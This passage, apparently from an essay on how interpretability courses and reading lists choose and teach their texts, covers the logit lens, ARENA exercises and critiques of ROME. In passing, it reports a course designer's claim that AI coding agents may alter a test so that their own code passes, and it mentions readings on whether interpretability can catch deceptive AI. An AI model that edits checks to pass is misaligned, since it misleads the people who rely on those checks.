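| BlueDot Impact | 2023 | *Zoom In*, *Toy Models* | *Feature Visualization*, Circuits thread, framework paper |
| Nanda, second list | 2024 | Framework paper, *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity* | Induction heads paper, CLIP neurons |
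| Loftus and colleagues, one class | 2024 | Framework paper | None |
| BlueDot Impact, later version | 2024 or after | *Zoom In* | *Toy Models*, induction heads paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, CLIP neurons |
| Fithian, UC Berkeley | 2026 | *Zoom In*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | None |
| Northeastern University | 2026 | A text on superposition, probably *Toy Models* | Framework paper |
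| Minneker, one lecture | 2026 | None | Framework paper, induction heads paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| MAIA, MIT | 2026 | Anthropic's attribution graphs | *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, *A global workspace in language models* |
| *New ARENA material* | 2026 | Coding exercises | None |

*Zoom In* is still assigned mostly where students discuss what interpretability is for. Courses and reading lists for students about to do research on language models, such as Northeastern's course, ARENA and Nanda's second list, leave it out.

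BlueDot Impact has since shortened its coverage of interpretability. Its *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course, and the outline in its *Unit 1* gives interpretability about two and a half of those hours. The outline lists times and topics but no articles.

### One week at Northeastern

Bau's 2026 course puts students in teams that each include a doctoral student from another field, computer science students and a mentor from his lab. Each team tries to write a publishable paper about how language models represent a concept from that other field. The first full week, in January 2026, had three required texts:

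1. A 2024 primer by Ferrando and others, which gives the class a shared vocabulary.
2. A 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which introduced a technique called the logit lens.
3. A 2024 paper by Wendler and others, which applies the logit lens to models that handle several languages.

The logit lens treats the residual stream after any layer as if it were the final one. It multiplies the stream at layer L by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax:

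probabilities = softmax(W_U x_L)

In the course's example, the guesses after "Miles Davis plays the" go from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet". A made-up model with a stream of two numbers shows how this can happen. The rows of its W_U are (2, 0) for "jazz", (1.5, 1.5) for "horn" and (0, 2) for "trumpet", and its second and third layers each add (−1, 1) to the stream.

| After layer | Residual stream | jazz | horn | trumpet |
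|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The class then uses the logit lens on a model through a website that requires no programming. Students give a multilingual model such as Llama-2 three French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "nuage" (cloud). They look for the layers where English words appear and the layers where Chinese words replace them. Wendler and others had found that the middle layers often decode to English, even though neither the prompt nor the answer is in English.

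Students discuss what this observation proves. The model may translate through English, but W_U was trained mostly on English text and may turn almost any vector into an English word, or the pattern may come from how the tokenizer splits words. Students have to design an experiment for each alternative and say what they would measure, which controls they would need and what result would convince them. For example, they could pass random vectors through W_U. If most of these also came out as English words, the original pattern would be weak evidence that the model translates through English. They could also replace the model's internal "cloud" with another word and check whether the Chinese answer changes. The course teaches such interventions in its fifth week.

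In a second exercise, students ask whether models understand puns. They compare the model's predictions for "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with and without two other puns before it, and look for the layer where "interest" appears. They can repeat this with larger and smaller models. A programming notebook is optional.

On Thursday, each team pitches a research project in five minutes, and the class assesses it with the FINER checklist (feasible, interesting, novel, ethical, relevant). By the following week, the teams need first signs that their idea is feasible. According to the course page, the immediate aim is to learn "to recognize the gap between observation and understanding".

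The week's online tutorial also helps explain why the framework paper could become optional. Students can learn the paper's most widely used idea, the residual stream, from a few lines in the tutorial, such as x1 = x0 + attention1(x0) + MLP1(x0). This formula is slightly simplified, since in most transformers the MLP layer reads the stream after the attention layer has added to it, as Loftus and colleagues had told the 2024 class.

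### Exercises in place of papers

In a 2024 list, Nanda recommends ARENA's tutorials first and the papers second for two common techniques, on the principle "exposition + code >> papers". BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* outlines ARENA's interpretability material, starting with building a transformer and then using a software library to find induction heads.

The 2026 exercises on attribution graphs involve more work than reading *Circuit Tracing*. Students write code to measure how strongly one feature affects another and to remove unimportant connections before using a ready-made library. Each ARENA set takes one to two days, while a discussion group might spend half an hour on an article.

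The designer also explains why students shouldn't just give a paper to an AI coding agent. The exercises have been tested, so students don't lose time on broken software, and they build on what students already know. They also include experiments that fail. In one, students have to work out why an attempt to steer a model (to change its behaviour by altering its activations) goes wrong. The designer argues that coding agents are good at writing a first version but may later change a test so that their own code passes.

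ARENA used to tell students not to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Its designer now generally recommends that students use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students can't easily tell which exercises are worthwhile before they understand the topic, though the advice may be realistic. The announcement includes no data on what students learn under either policy.

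### Linear algebra and length

Northeastern requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning and some programming before the course begins. Nanda and Smith put linear algebra first in their guide to the skills newcomers need, and suggest 3Blue1Brown's videos or the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. They think people "wildly overestimate" how much they need. But Nanda recommends being able to program a simple transformer from scratch before reading the framework paper, and many beginners won't be able to do that.

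Safety fellowships usually require less background. BlueDot expects students to know roughly how language models are trained, and offers a two-hour course to those who don't. That background is enough for *Zoom In*, but probably not for the framework paper. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), from another fellowship, has an optional week of machine learning basics before the first meeting, and warns that the readings for this week take much longer than those for any other.

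Another approach is to expect less of a first reading. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, an optional text in BlueDot's later list, has beginners read through a long glossary of the field, aiming for a rough idea of what 80% of its sections are about.

Teachers deal with long material mainly by cutting it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Feng allots 30 minutes of a discussion session to *Zoom In*, 25 to Astral Codex Ten's explanation and 10 to Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. ARENA split its long set on sparse autoencoders in two. In the framework paper, Nanda tells readers to skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which have the "worst effort per unit insight", and in *Toy Models*, nearly everything after the second section.

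His cuts to the induction heads paper are riskier. He recommends its key concepts and its first and fourth arguments, and finds the rest overly rigorous. Readers who follow his advice will learn the paper's claim and see the correlation observed during training, but they will skip the third argument, which covers experiments in which researchers switched the heads off. Those experiments are the best evidence for the claim in small models.

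### Corrections beside older claims

Some teachers assign criticism alongside the articles. BlueDot's later list pairs *Zoom In* with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. A week after *Zoom In*, Fithian assigns essays in which Nanda questions the field's most ambitious goals. MAIA ends its interpretability readings with Nanda's argument that the field will never reliably catch deceptive AI. These texts are about whether interpretability is useful for safety, so they won't help a student judge whether a particular circuit or picture is right.

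Corrections to specific claims are less common. Nanda warns in his 2024 list that the framework paper "somewhat overstates" how fully people can understand even tiny attention-only transformers, and he links to critiques. The lists that include *Feature Visualization* leave out the later experiments in which ordinary photographs helped people more than the article's pictures did. Timing partly explains this for the lists from 2020 to 2023, but the first of those experiments was published in 2020.

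Nanda teaches corrections best through a group of papers he calls "back-and-forths". One concerns ROME, a method that edits a fact stored in a language model, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He describes the method, asks readers to find the flaw and hides his answer in a simple letter-substitution cipher. His answer is that ROME adds a strong signal for the new fact without deleting the old one. The edit can therefore work in a layer that never held the original fact. It also affects other sentences, and a later paper found that an edited model could give Rome as Obama's birthplace if the text had just mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

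Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples would suit the same treatment, but none of the lists in the table includes it. The MIT course of January 2020 doesn't name the discussion among its readings, even though Shibani Santurkar, a co-author of the disputed paper, helped lead a session there on adversarial examples.

### Assigned is not the same as read

A reading list shows which texts a teacher chose, but not whether students opened, finished or understood them. The lists also aren't independent of one another. Feng's session has nearly the same core texts as BlueDot's later list, in the same order, so the two together are hardly stronger evidence for *Zoom In* than either one alone.

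A few courses collect something closer to evidence. In Northeastern University's *Practical Deep Networks* (2024), another of Bau's courses, students hand in questions about the reading the day before class and their notebooks afterwards. The questions could show a teacher which passages confuse people, though a student can write a decent one after reading two pages. Exercises with automatic tests, like ARENA's, are harder to fake, though language models now make it easier. One commenter on ARENA's announcement had started the earlier material, stalled and taken a long break.

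Nanda thinks his second list was worth the five to ten hours it took him, because he has pointed many people to it and imagines many others have read it. His impression is reasonable, but it is little evidence of what they learned. About a year and a half later, he also wrote that the list "direly needs an update". MAIA updates its curriculum faster and has already archived the spring 2026 version.

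Students in Northeastern's 2026 course can volunteer for a study of its learning outcomes. Unless the study compares groups with different readings, it will measure what students learned over the whole term, including from their own research projects, and won't show how much they learned from any one article.
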